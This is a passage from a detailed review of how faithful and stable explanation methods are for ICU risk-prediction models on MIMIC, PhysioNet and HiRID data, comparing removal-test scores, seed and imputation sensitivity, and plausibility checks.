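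CPD can also mislead, because a ranking can inflate its score by alternating between risk-raising and risk-lowering measurements. A neural network's predicted risk usually flattens out near 0 and 1, so removing several risk-raising measurements in a row soon leaves little room for further change. Alternating keeps the risk in the middle, where each removal changes it more. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that methods should not use the signs of their credits to order the measurements.

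CPD also ranks measurements by the absolute size of their credit, so a program that reversed every sign would get the same score, even though it would show the high lactate as having lowered the risk.

### Small changes on MIMIC-III mortality

For several years researchers tested most new time-series explanation methods on MIMIC-III mortality, with one prediction per patient. These methods included Dynamask, WinIT, ExtremalMask and ContraLSP, a 2024 method that learns sparse masks by contrasting records with one another. Jang and colleagues reran all four on a single recurrent network. They replaced the top-ranked 20% of the data with zeros to compute the older measures, and removed 50 points one at a time to compute CPD.

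| Method | Predictions unchanged, 20% masked | Comprehensiveness × 100 | CPD, 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 98.9% | 0.3 | 0.020 |
| Dynamask | 97.4% | 1.6 | 0.052 |
| ExtremalMask | 93.2% | 23.4 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 12.7 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 0.1 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.4 | 0.366 |

The results table labels the "unchanged" column "accuracy", which is easy to misread. Jang and colleagues define it as the share of predictions that stay the same after masking, so it compares the model's predictions with its earlier ones, not with which patients died. This is the right comparison for faithfulness because removing a misleading input that the model relies on can bring its predictions closer to the real outcomes. The correct explanation would then fail a test based on those outcomes.

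Removing the fifth of the data that a method ranked as most important left at least 92% of predictions unchanged, whichever method was used. For most methods, more than 97% were unchanged.

Part of the reason is that the measure counts only changes of class. If masking lowers a patient's predicted risk from 0.31 to 0.13, the patient is still a predicted survivor, so the change isn't counted. About 13% of patients in this task die, and a model may predict death for fewer than that. If it predicted death for 8% of patients, and masking changed all of those predictions to survival, 92% of predictions would still be unchanged. The two best scores in the column could therefore be close to the limit masking can reach. The comprehensiveness column has no such limit, but apart from ExtremalMask and ContraLSP, every method Jang and colleagues tested scored between −1.7 and 1.6.

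Those two exceptions look much more faithful than the rest only when CPD is ignored. With CPD included, integrated gradients, a general method from 2017, moves from the middle of the table to near the top, and ContraLSP drops to the bottom. Jang and colleagues found that ExtremalMask and ContraLSP tend to give zero importance to data that counted against the prediction, much as method B ranks the blood pressure last.

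They also showed how easily a method can score well on the older measure by first removing the data that supports the prediction. With 10% of the data masked, ExtremalMask left 93.0% of predictions unchanged and integrated gradients left 97.4%. Sorting the same integrated-gradients credits by sign, so that supporting data was removed first, reduced the integrated-gradients figure to 85.5%, better than any specialised method in the comparison. The sorting lowered CPD from 0.342 to 0.248.

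CPD values are also small in practical terms. The formula in Jang and colleagues' paper sums the changes for both classes, death and survival, so each change in predicted risk counts twice. A CPD of 0.342 over 50 removals means the predicted risk moved by about 0.17 in total, or about a third of a percentage point per removal.

TIMING, the method the paper proposes, is a version of integrated gradients. Standard integrated gradients scales the whole record down to zero at once, which keeps the relations between hours intact and produces records unlike any the model was trained on. TIMING keeps random stretches of the record at their real values, scales down only the rest, and averages the results over many random selections. Its CPD is 7% higher than that of integrated gradients, a difference of 0.024, but each score has a standard error of 0.021.

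The gap also depends on what replaces the removed data. When Jang and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with zeros, TIMING scored 0.597 and integrated gradients 0.549. With average values instead, the scores were 0.250 and 0.243, and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, tied with TIMING. Integrated gradients and TIMING both use zero as their baseline, so the zero test measures the kind of change they were designed to explain.

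### DeltaSHAP on hourly predictions

Predicting mortality once per stay is a poor proxy for a bedside alarm. Kim and colleagues tested explanations of hourly predictions, using about 2.5 million from the MIMIC-III decompensation task and 1.1 million from the PhysioNet 2019 sepsis task, with the same type of recurrent network for both. They removed the top-ranked quarter of the variables measured in the newest hour by replacing their values with the patient's previous ones.

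Their main measure averages CPD over the number of removals, which gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. For method A in the small example, CPD is 0.12 after one removal and 0.21 after two, so the average is 0.165. Method B's average is 0.15. The table gives the published scores, which are multiplied by 10,000. High values are better in the "top" columns and low values in the "bottom" columns.

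| Method | Decompensation, top removed | Decompensation, bottom removed | Sepsis, top removed | Sepsis, bottom removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP | 22.59 | 3.04 | 3.68 | 0.89 |
| DeepLIFT | 13.95 | 14.35 | 2.24 | 2.45 |
| Occlusion | 13.55 | 14.14 | 2.34 | 2.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.46 | 14.51 | 2.28 | 2.42 |
| Augmented occlusion | 13.08 | 15.14 | 3.27 | 1.03 |
| FIT | 12.60 | 16.16 | 2.15 | 3.08 |
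| WinIT | 10.06 | 16.56 | 1.27 | 3.23 |
| LIME | 8.20 | 21.58 | 1.13 | 3.58 |
| GradientSHAP | 6.20 | 19.68 | 0.96 | 3.09 |

DeltaSHAP leads the second-best method by 62% on decompensation but only 13% on sepsis. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with a reference record, drops from second on decompensation to fifth on sepsis, while augmented occlusion, which draws its substitutes from other patients, rises from fifth to second. The remaining six methods keep their order. A developer who chose DeepLIFT because it came second on decompensation would have a method that did 31% worse than augmented occlusion on sepsis. However, augmented occlusion is hardly practical at the bedside, since it took 14 seconds per batch on the sepsis data, compared with 0.02 seconds for DeltaSHAP.

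The ranking of the methods depends more on the measure than on the task. Kim and colleagues also recorded how much each removal changed the model's accuracy against the true outcomes. On decompensation, removing FIT's top-ranked variables changed the AUROC by 0.0408 on average, compared with 0.0395 for DeltaSHAP, although FIT ranked sixth by change in prediction. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also had slightly larger effects on AUROC than DeltaSHAP. On sepsis, DeltaSHAP had the largest effect on AUROC, but augmented occlusion and FIT had larger effects on average precision, a measure of how reliable the model's high-risk predictions are (0.00242 for both, compared with 0.00225 for DeltaSHAP). Kim and colleagues write that DeltaSHAP "consistently outperforms all baselines", which is true of the change in prediction but not of these measures.

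Without the multiplication, DeltaSHAP's winning scores are average changes in risk of 0.23 percentage points on decompensation and 0.04 on sepsis. Most hours in intensive care are uneventful, so a low average is expected and can hide large effects on a few patients. There are signs of this on decompensation, where removing DeltaSHAP's top-ranked variables changed average precision by 0.156. On sepsis, average precision also changed very little. Doctors see explanations only when an alert appears, and a comparison limited to those hours might rank the methods differently.

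### Where the lead comes from

DeltaSHAP calculates its credits by replacing each new value with the patient's previous one, and the test removes measurements in the same way. When Kim and colleagues made DeltaSHAP use zeros instead but left the test unchanged, its decompensation score fell from 22.58 to 8.49, which would put it seventh of the nine methods, between WinIT and LIME.

The Shapley part of the method contributes far less. Averaging over 25 random orderings gives 22.58, while a single random ordering gives 22.14. With one ordering, DeltaSHAP is little more than occlusion with forward filling. No other method in the table uses forward filling, as the occlusion method substitutes zeros or random noise. Plain occlusion with forward filling would be the obvious baseline to add, and it might well score close to DeltaSHAP.

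The test is reasonable for a monitoring alarm. When staff don't measure something, this network receives a forward-filled value, so substituting that value for a new result gives it a realistic input and shows what it would have predicted without the result. DeltaSHAP explains that change in prediction better than its rivals. But a method that compares the patient with a zero baseline measures a different effect, and its low score here doesn't show that it measures that effect badly.

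The "bottom removed" scores can also be averages of mostly zeros. When Kim and colleagues remove low-ranked variables, they remove as many as a quarter of the measured variables plus all the unmeasured ones. If a record has 34 variables and staff measured 8 of them this hour, the test removes the 28 lowest-ranked variables. DeltaSHAP gives zero credit to unmeasured variables, so its lowest 28 are the 26 unmeasured variables and 2 measured ones. With forward filling, removing an unmeasured variable puts back the value that is already there, so the first 26 removals change nothing. The final score averages over all 28 steps, including those 26 zeros.

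Integrated gradients can give credit to old values that the software has carried forward. If enough of these get more credit than the new measurements, all 8 measured variables can rank among the lowest 28, and the test removes every new measurement. This would explain why, for every method except DeltaSHAP, removing the variables ranked as unimportant changed the decompensation prediction more than removing those ranked as important. Kim and colleagues present the exception as evidence of DeltaSHAP's faithfulness, but much of the difference probably comes from how many real measurements the test removed under each ranking.

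The same difference affects the "top removed" columns. With 8 measured variables, the test removes 2. If a method ranks a carried-forward lactate value first, one of its two removals is wasted, even if the network relied heavily on that value. This cannot happen with DeltaSHAP, which gives unmeasured variables zero credit. A random ranking with the same rule would show how much of DeltaSHAP's lead comes from the rule alone, but the comparison includes no random ranking.

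### A dictionary of patterns in time

Yeo and colleagues included a random ranking and tested each method under three substitution rules. Their method, the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder, works on the numbers inside a trained model instead of its inputs. It learns a dictionary of 1,280 patterns that combine to rebuild the model's internal state. Each pattern is tied to at most three variables and up to four bell-shaped windows in time, which Yeo and colleagues call islands. One pattern, for example, combines blood urea, creatinine and urine output, and in one patient it was active around hour 33. A second network, the selector, picks the islands that matter for each prediction, and the software passes their weight back to the individual measurements.

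Five types of model were trained on the first 48 hours of 28,626 stays in MIMIC-III and 46,140 in MIMIC-IV. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than a week. The scores below are AOPC, averaged over both databases and all three tasks, after replacing 5% to 50% of the measurements with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable. TSR is a gradient method that rescales importance first by hour and then by variable. HyMaTE, BAT and STraTS are published designs for hospital records.

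| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island autoencoder | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| TSR | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Attention weights | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | – | 0.016 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
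| FIT | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Random ranking | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The island autoencoder ranks first on four of the five models and near the bottom on the fifth, STraTS. Yeo and colleagues trace the low ranking to a step in STraTS that repeatedly averages its internal numbers, which blurs the differences between measurements. When they replaced that step, the island autoencoder's score on MIMIC-III mortality rose from 0.015 to 0.044. The score for integrated gradients fell from 0.064 to 0.048 but remained higher.

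TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, performs within 0.01 of a random ranking on four models. Its adaptation to irregular records may partly explain this. TimeSHAP scores individual measurements only for the hours and variables it has already identified as important, so most measurements have no ranking of their own.

TimeSHAP scores much better on a different measure. On MIMIC-III mortality with the plain transformer, Yeo and colleagues also kept only the top-ranked 10% of measurements and recorded how far the prediction moved. It moved by 0.029 with TimeSHAP, 0.056 with a random ranking and 0.164 with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients, which was far better than chance at finding measurements whose removal changed the prediction, was far worse than chance at finding a small set that reproduced it.

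AOPC also doesn't solve the cancel-out problem. On the same task, the island autoencoder's comprehensiveness rises to 0.200 with 30% of the measurements replaced, then falls to 0.146 with 50%. The later replacements must have moved the prediction back towards its original value.

The selector had an advantage over the other leading methods because it was trained for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, though on the dictionary and not on the measurements themselves. One part of its training penalises it when the chosen islands alone fail to reproduce the model's output, and another part when removing them fails to weaken the prediction. Without the trained selector, ranking the same islands by a gradient score gives 0.035 on the plain transformer, well below the 0.060 of integrated gradients.

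Training for the test explains only part of the result. On MIMIC-III mortality, a selector with the same objective but no dictionary scored 0.038, compared with 0.149 for the full method. A dictionary therefore helps, but the islands don't seem to. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with a modified selector reached 0.155, and removing the time windows from the full method lowered its score by only 0.004. Yeo and colleagues accept that the islands mainly make the patterns easier to read.

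The researchers also had to choose which layer of each model to analyse. For the pretrained transformer, the score on MIMIC-III mortality ranged from 0.029 for the last layer to 0.216 for the fourth from last. They used the layer that scored 0.091 because, on several tasks, explanations from the top-scoring layer agreed with organ-failure scores hardly more than would be expected by chance.

### The same explanations under three rules

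The main table uses the nearest-value rule. In their appendices, Yeo and colleagues repeat the comparison, once with the measurements deleted and once with them replaced by population medians. The table shows the best method for each model, with the island autoencoder's score in brackets where another method did better.

| Model | Nearest value | Deletion | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Island autoencoder, 0.086 | Island autoencoder, 0.197 | Integrated gradients, 0.100 (0.092) |
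| Pretrained transformer | Island autoencoder, 0.076 | Island autoencoder, 0.071 | Integrated gradients, 0.086 (0.071) |
| HyMaTE | Island autoencoder, 0.097 | Attention weights, 0.143 (0.118) | Island autoencoder, 0.099 |
| BAT | Island autoencoder, 0.043 | TSR, 0.100 (0.074) | TSR, 0.071 (0.038) |
| STraTS | TSR, 0.071 (0.016) | Dynamask, 0.252 (0.067) | Integrated gradients, 0.106 (0.015) |

The island autoencoder comes first on four of the five models under the nearest-value rule, on two under deletion and on one under the median rule, where its lead over integrated gradients is 0.001. The models, the patients and the measure are the same throughout. (Dynamask's result on STraTS is uncertain even under one rule. Its nearest-value score is 0.034 in the summary table, but the separate results for each task average about 0.090, which would put it first.)

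Some of these reversals probably occur because a method's baseline matches the replacement values used in the removal test. Yeo and colleagues gave integrated gradients a median baseline, and it has the highest score on three models when the removal test also uses medians. DeltaSHAP shows the same pattern with forward filling, as does TIMING with zeros. Attention weights on the plain transformer score 0.191 under deletion, close to the highest score, but only 0.053 under the nearest-value rule. Deletion removes the record that staff took a measurement, while the nearest-value rule keeps the measurement and changes its value. Attention may therefore be identifying measurements whose presence affected the model's prediction, regardless of their values.

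TimeSHAP used the same substitutes as the test under all three rules and still scored poorly on most models, so matching the test's rule isn't enough by itself to ensure a good score.

A removal test can therefore show only that, for a given model, task and substitute, one ranking picks out measurements that affect the prediction more than those picked by another ranking or at random. Integrated gradients and TSR beat a random ranking on every model under every rule, which is good evidence that they detect something the models use. The tests can't establish that the explanation for a particular patient is faithful, because the scores are averages. They also provide little evidence about short lists, such as the three measurements shown in an alert. If a 48-hour record holds 1,000 measurements, even the smallest removal in Yeo and colleagues' test takes away 50.

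### Retraining and known answers

A prediction can also change because the altered record is unlike the training data, rather than because the removed measurement was important. One way to address this is to remove the top-ranked inputs from all the records, train a new model on what is left and measure how much accuracy drops. The new model is trained on records with those gaps, so they are no longer unusual inputs.

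But retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. As with the care-intensity features in MIMIC-IV, a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the original model ignored the removed inputs, because the new model can switch to others that carry some of the same information.

Retraining results are harder to interpret when the software removes different measurements for each patient. Suppose a method ranks lactate first for high-risk patients and heart rate first for everyone else. After removal, missing lactate marks the high-risk patients, and the new model can learn to predict risk from its absence. The model's accuracy may hardly fall even though the method found the right measurements.

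Another response is to simulate records in which the outcome depends on known variables at known times. Jang and colleagues used two such datasets to measure precision, the share of highlighted data that was relevant, and recall, the share of relevant data that the method highlighted.

| Method | Switch-Feature: precision | Switch-Feature: recall | Switch-Feature: CPD | State: precision | State: recall | State: CPD |
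|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtremalMask | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.174 | 0.557 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| LIME | 0.949 | 0.391 | 0.195 | 0.944 | 0.333 | 0.163 |
| FIT | 0.522 | 0.437 | 0.106 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.057 |
| Dynamask | 0.362 | 0.754 | 0.069 | 0.335 | 0.506 | 0.052 |

ExtremalMask had the best precision on Switch-Feature but missed nearly everything that mattered on State. Its CPD on Switch-Feature was lower than LIME's, so which of the two looks better depends on whether they are judged by the removal test or against the known answers. Success in a simulation also may not carry over to hospital records. WinIT was almost perfect on simulated delayed effects, where FIT failed completely, but on MIMIC-III mortality WinIT's CPD was 0.020 and FIT's was 0.015.

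Jang and colleagues question the known answers in simulated data because researchers know what determined the outcome but not what the trained model learned to use. A model might predict well from a variable that is only correlated with the true cause, and a faithful explanation of that model would then be counted as wrong.

Writing the model by hand avoids this problem. The toy model that gave the woman a risk of 0.31 uses only her heart rate and whether staff tested her lactate. A researcher could run it on real intensive-care records, with their gaps and routine tests, and check each method's explanation against the formula. Any method that credited the lactate value of 3.8 instead of the test order would be wrong, even if it scored well on a removal test.

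## Whether explanations stay the same when they should

A developer can find some faults in an explanation by generating it again, without a removal test or a known answer. The woman's alert listed lactate, heart rate and age. If someone reran the software with the same model and record and got platelets, temperature and age, at least one of the lists would be wrong or incomplete. But if the hospital had retrained the model between runs, both lists could be faithful, because two equally accurate models can rely on different measurements.

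### The same model and the same record

LIME estimates its credits from randomly altered copies of the record, so its results vary from run to run. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured this variation for a sepsis model. They trained a recurrent network on MIMIC-III data from 15,309 patients, 1,221 of whom developed sepsis. The network took 25 variables over 24 hours, or 600 inputs, and reached an AUROC of about 0.75. They ran LIME 20 times on each of two randomly chosen patients, with 1,000 altered copies per run.

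They compared the runs with the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear on at least one list. Two five-item lists that share two items score 2/8, or 0.25.

| Inputs compared | LIME, patient 1 | LIME, patient 2 | S-LIME, patient 1 | S-LIME, patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top three | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top five | 0.26 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.78 |

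About two-thirds of the pairs of LIME runs disagreed on the most important input. The figures somewhat overstate the disagreement a doctor would notice, because each input is one variable in one hour. A list with temperature at hour 23 counts as different from one with temperature at hour 24, although an alert might print "temperature" for both.

S-LIME, the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, adds inputs to the explanation one at a time. Before adding one, it tests whether the best candidate's lead over the runner-up would probably hold up with fresh copies. The lead has to exceed

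Z × √(2V / n)

where n is the number of copies, V is the estimated variance of the difference between the two candidates, and Z depends on how certain the developer wants to be. If the lead is only a third of that, the software needs about nine times as many copies, so 1,000 becomes 9,000. Zhou and colleagues set the limit at 100,000.

With more copies, every run produces nearly the same straight-line approximation, but that line may still fit the network badly. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few inputs may not suit a recurrent network at all. A developer could also make ordinary LIME perfectly repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, but the list shown to the doctor would be just as arbitrary as before.

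In SHAP, chance enters through a different route, the background sample of other patients with which its neural-network software compares each patient. Developers usually draw this sample at random. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to predict death in MIMIC-III and redrew the background 100 times at each of several sizes. They ranked 21 variables by their total credit over 13,476 patients, cut the ranking into quarters, and compared each quarter between redraws. The average Jaccard index was 0.87 with 100 background patients, the number suggested in SHAP's documentation, and 0.92 with 1,000. The top and bottom of the ranking were steadier than the middle, and the index for the second quarter was only 0.79 with 100 background patients.

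A three-line alert uses only the top of the ranking, which is more stable. But a ranking for one patient isn't smoothed by averaging over thousands of others. For individual patients, Yuan and colleagues found that the variance of lactate's attribution fell about sevenfold when the background sample grew from 100 patients to 1,000, so the larger sample is well worth the extra computation.

Developers can also report how much an explanation varies between runs instead of trying to remove the variation. *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) does this for learned masks using Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network on each run. Repeated runs give each measurement an average mask value and a spread. A lactate result with a mask value of 0.9 ± 0.05 could then rank above a heart rate with 0.9 ± 0.4.

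The sampled masks were inconsistent, so Yadav and Subbian added two penalties during training, one that favours clear-cut masks and one that reduces their variance. Because of the variance penalty, a small spread may mean either that only one explanation fits the model or that training suppressed the alternatives. Learning the mask from scratch many times and checking whether the reported spread covers the differences between runs would help to distinguish the two.

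### A different method on the same model

Switching explanation methods also leaves the model and the record unchanged, but two methods can disagree without either being faulty. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) measured the correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance in models that read clinical notes. On a mortality task, the average correlation was 0.33 in one set of results and 0.76 in another, so the amount of disagreement depends heavily on the set-up.

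A correlation doesn't show which method reflects the model more accurately. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods with removal tests on MIMIC-IV. It tested three models on each of three tasks (predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes), giving nine model-task pairs. It scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) on about 1,000 samples per task and counted the pairs in which one method beat another.

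| Method | Beat a random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM, a gradient method designed for language models | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention has only six pairs because one of the three models has no attention layer. LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than a random ranking in three pairs, so some of the disagreement between methods comes from methods that describe the model poorly. Fan and colleagues ran LIME with 200 altered copies. Zhou and colleagues got unstable lists even with five times as many, so run-to-run noise may explain part of LIME's low score.

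DeepLIFT did worse than chance in three cases, all on models with attention layers. Fan and colleagues think DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer calculation conflicts with how attention compensates for changes in its input. They also found that adding an attention layer to the recurrent network barely changed its accuracy on most measures. A hospital could therefore add attention to its model, see the same AUROC as before, and not notice that the DeepLIFT explanations had become worse.

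### The same design, trained again

Neural networks start training from random numbers, so training the same design twice on the same records produces two different models. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based recurrent network that differed only in these starting numbers. The models predicted death and classified patients by severity of illness. Yadav and Subbian found significant inconsistencies in the models' attention scores for the same patient. In plots of the scores, the high values did not consistently fall on the same variables at the same times. This second finding comes from inspecting the plots by eye, which doesn't show how many lines of a three-line alert would change.

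*Signal or noise?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.52 between attribution maps from electrocardiogram classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The correlation was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, which should depend on only a few segments of the trace.

The paper treats this as a weakness of the explanations and cites implementation invariance, the principle that two models should have matching attributions if they give the same output for every possible input. But the paper's models only had similarly high accuracy, which is a much weaker condition. The paper also acknowledges that different starting numbers can lead to different but equally valid internal representations.

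For each patient in the imaginary intensive-care unit, model A (heart rate only) and model B (lactate order only) predict the same risk, and retraining could produce either model. A faithful explanation must change from "heart rate" to "lactate order" when model B replaces model A. Conditional Shapley values would pass a stability test here only because they don't distinguish between the two models.

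The cause of the variation in the 1,000-model study is less clear. A trained attention model normally gives the same weights for the same record, so the variation must have come from differences between the models. That doesn't prove the models relied on different measurements, since attention weights can change without affecting the prediction. Running integrated gradients on the same thousand models would help settle whether they did. If the resulting credits agreed across models, the problem would be treating attention as a measure of importance. If they also disagreed, the models probably do work differently. The electrocardiogram results make disagreement plausible, though they concern another kind of data.

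Fan and colleagues found attention to be the most faithful basis for explanations, which can be reconciled with the 1,000-model study. Their method multiplies attention by gradients, which account for attention's effect on the output. They also tested each explanation against the model it described, and a method could describe every model correctly but still give a different list for each.

Developers can reduce the variation by changing how they train the network. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found large differences in attention between seeds, particularly on a diabetes task built from MIMIC records, and reduced them by averaging the network's weights during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series* (Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues, 2020) instead trains several networks and uses them together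 to attach an uncertainty to the explanation. This makes sense if the hospital calculates the risk from all the networks, but if it uses only one, the explanations from the others are irrelevant to its alert.

For the same reason, variation between seeds matters less to a doctor who needs to know why the installed model raised an alert than to a researcher looking for early signs of sepsis. If a variable appears in the explanations of only some equally accurate models, that is weak evidence that it is an early sign.

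### Averages that hide disagreement

Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026) report much higher stability in *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*. They retrained several networks on different parts of the PhysioNet 2019 data, including splits that left out a whole intensive-care unit. For their best model, the rankings of the top ten SHAP variables had an average correlation of 0.91, and they conclude that its "reasoning process remains stable".

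The figure describes rankings for the model as a whole, which average over many patients. Suppose one version of a model gives the first patient credits of 0.10 for lactate and 0.02 for heart rate, and gives the second patient the reverse. Another version swaps the two patients' credits. Both versions average 0.06 for each variable, but they give the most credit to different variables for each patient. Average rankings can therefore be highly correlated even when individual explanations are unstable, as they were in the 1,000-model study.

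Taparugssanagorn and colleagues also take the consistency as confirmation that their models don't depend on artefacts of one fold or unit. But consistency can't rule out an artefact that all the splits share. The researchers filled missing values with medians, and a model can learn to treat the median as a sign that a test wasn't done. If the models from every split did this, "lactate" could rank high each time because of whether it was measured rather than its level, and the explanation would be equally misleading in every split.

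### The same patients with other values filled in

Imputation changes the record as well as the model trained on it. In the PhysioNet 2019 comparison by Siddappa and colleagues, each pipeline flagged 1,211 patients, and the lists overlapped as follows:

- Forward filling had a Jaccard index of 0.40 to 0.45 with every other pipeline.
- Pairs of the other eight imputation methods scored 0.50 to 0.75. In 22 of these 28 pairs, the two AUROCs did not differ significantly.
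- The lowest score among those 22 pairs was 0.52, which means that about 385 patients on each list are missing from the other.

The choice of imputation may not explain all of this disagreement. The most similar pair, with an index of 0.75, was two neural networks of the same design that differed only in their random noise, and even they disagreed on about 170 patients. Siddappa and colleagues used one random seed for the whole study, so they can't say how much two runs of an identical pipeline would differ, or how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

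Most patients flagged under only one of two imputation methods are not septic. The overlap between forward filling and one of the neural networks was 0.42 among all flagged patients but 0.57 among septic ones. Changing the imputation method therefore replaces many false alarms with other false alarms, and if the software explains its alerts, it will list reasons for each new one.

Siddappa and colleagues did not calculate attributions, so their results can't show how often two pipelines would flag the same patient for different reasons. The results do suggest why only one pipeline flags some patients. Forward filling may carry an old abnormal result through hours without a new test, while the other methods fill those hours with something closer to an average. Among septic patients whom only forward filling flagged, the average risk was 0.13 with forward filling and 0.08 with the neural network.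 If this is the reason, a faithful explanation from the forward-filling pipeline should cite the carried-forward result, which the other pipeline's data would not contain. Both explanations would be correct for their own models, but neither would show whether the patient is still deteriorating. Siddappa and colleagues caution that forward filling may only be repeating outdated extremes.

Direct comparisons of attributions give mixed results. *Mission imputable* (2026) compared SHAP rankings on complete and imputed versions of a hospital dataset. The same blood counts ranked highest in both versions when a random forest was used to diagnose COVID-19. When a support vector machine was used to predict deterioration, the paper reports "subtle but important shifts" in the rankings. Both the task and the model differed, so either could explain the contrast.

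A change in an explanation doesn't by itself show which version is right. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) measured the error in Shapley values when some hospitals never record certain variables. Filling in those variables before calculating Shapley values gave a mean squared error up to 3.1 times that of methods without imputation. The bias was systematic, so rerunning the calculation would reproduce it. Intensive-care records mostly have scattered gaps instead of whole missing columns, so the size of the error may differ there.

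### Five minutes later

A patient's condition seldom changes much in five minutes, so a doctor would expect the explanation for a prediction to stay roughly the same too. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, tested whether it does, using 14 explanation methods on HiRID. Every five minutes, their model estimates the risk that circulatory failure will begin within 12 hours. They define circulatory failure as a lactate above 2 mmol/L together with either low blood pressure or the use of a drug to support blood pressure. The records cover 231 variables over seven days in five-minute steps, so a complete attribution map has 465,696 cells.

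Yadav and Subbian compared the maps from two neighbouring time steps for most of the methods, including integrated gradients, SHAP variants and occlusion, and found that the maps changed sharply. Gradient and SHAP methods also assigned almost all the importance to the current step rather than the preceding hours. The evidence is plots for two patients, whom the researchers chose because they had complete seven-day records and more than one period of failure. The plots illustrate that the problem can occur, but not how often.

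Some of the change may come from how the maps are lined up. If a method credits the newest blood pressure at step 199 and again at step 200, the highlighted cell moves one column to the right. The two maps would differ in a cell-by-cell comparison, although an alert would print "blood pressure" both times. The chosen moments also fall during circulatory failure, while the task covers only patients who are not already in failure. The model may behave erratically at those moments, and a faithful explanation would then be erratic too.

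Yadav and Subbian also observed an error that is more clearly due to the explanation methods. Occlusion and similar methods sometimes gave credit to measurements taken after the prediction. They had built the model so that later data could not affect an earlier prediction, so the correct credit for those measurements is zero.

When a model's output can legitimately change, it helps to look at the predicted risk alongside the explanation. In *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured how steady the risk is by taking pairs of moments up to ten minutes apart, dividing the change in risk by the time between them, and averaging the results. Two neural networks predicting dangerously low blood sugar, Mamba and GPT-2, had similar AUROCs (0.745 and 0.734), but GPT-2's risk fluctuated about four times as much (0.027 against 0.007).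 If the credits for such a model add up to its risk, they have to fluctuate too. A large change in the explanation is more suspicious when the risk has hardly moved and no new measurement has arrived.

Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks because Dynamask and ExtremalMask gave smoother maps for both patients, with credit rising before the failure began. But the comparison favours the masks, because they produce one map for the whole stay, while most of the other methods produce a new map for every prediction. The masks were therefore not tested on whether neighbouring maps agree. Dynamask's training also rewards smoothness, so a smooth map is not evidence that the model itself uses the data smoothly.

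A mask fitted to all seven days also uses predictions the model had not yet made when the alarm sounded. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to fit a new mask at each step, using only the record up to that point, and compare masks from neighbouring steps on many patients.

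## Comparing explanations with medical knowledge

In published papers, researchers most often check explanations by listing the variables with the largest average SHAP values and pointing out that doctors already associate them with sepsis or death. This check tests only whether the explanations are plausible, and it involves neither removing inputs nor rerunning the software.

Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death and other outcomes in adults with sepsis. Of the studies, 64 included explainability, but only 27 tested the model on outside data and three tested it prospectively. The reviewers judged 45 to be at high risk of bias. They recorded which explanation methods each study used, but their list of extracted items does not include whether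 anyone tested the explanations.

Another 2026 review covers 37 studies that predicted sepsis itself, all using the Sepsis-3 definition. The odds that a study used explainability methods rose by about 67% a year. Vital signs such as heart rate and temperature dominated the feature importance rankings, while C-reactive protein and procalcitonin, two blood markers that doctors use when they suspect infection, rarely came near the top. The reviewers see this as a gap between the models and clinical knowledge, and they attribute it largely to the data. Few models received C-reactive protein as an input, and even fewer received procalcitonin. An explanation that listed procalcitonin for a model that never received it would be more plausible but less faithful to the model.

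Researchers have not agreed on a better way to assess explanations. *Explainable AI Advances Sepsis Prediction in ICUs*, a news summary of a third review (Athukorala and Ilmini, 2026), reports that studies assess interpretability in different ways.

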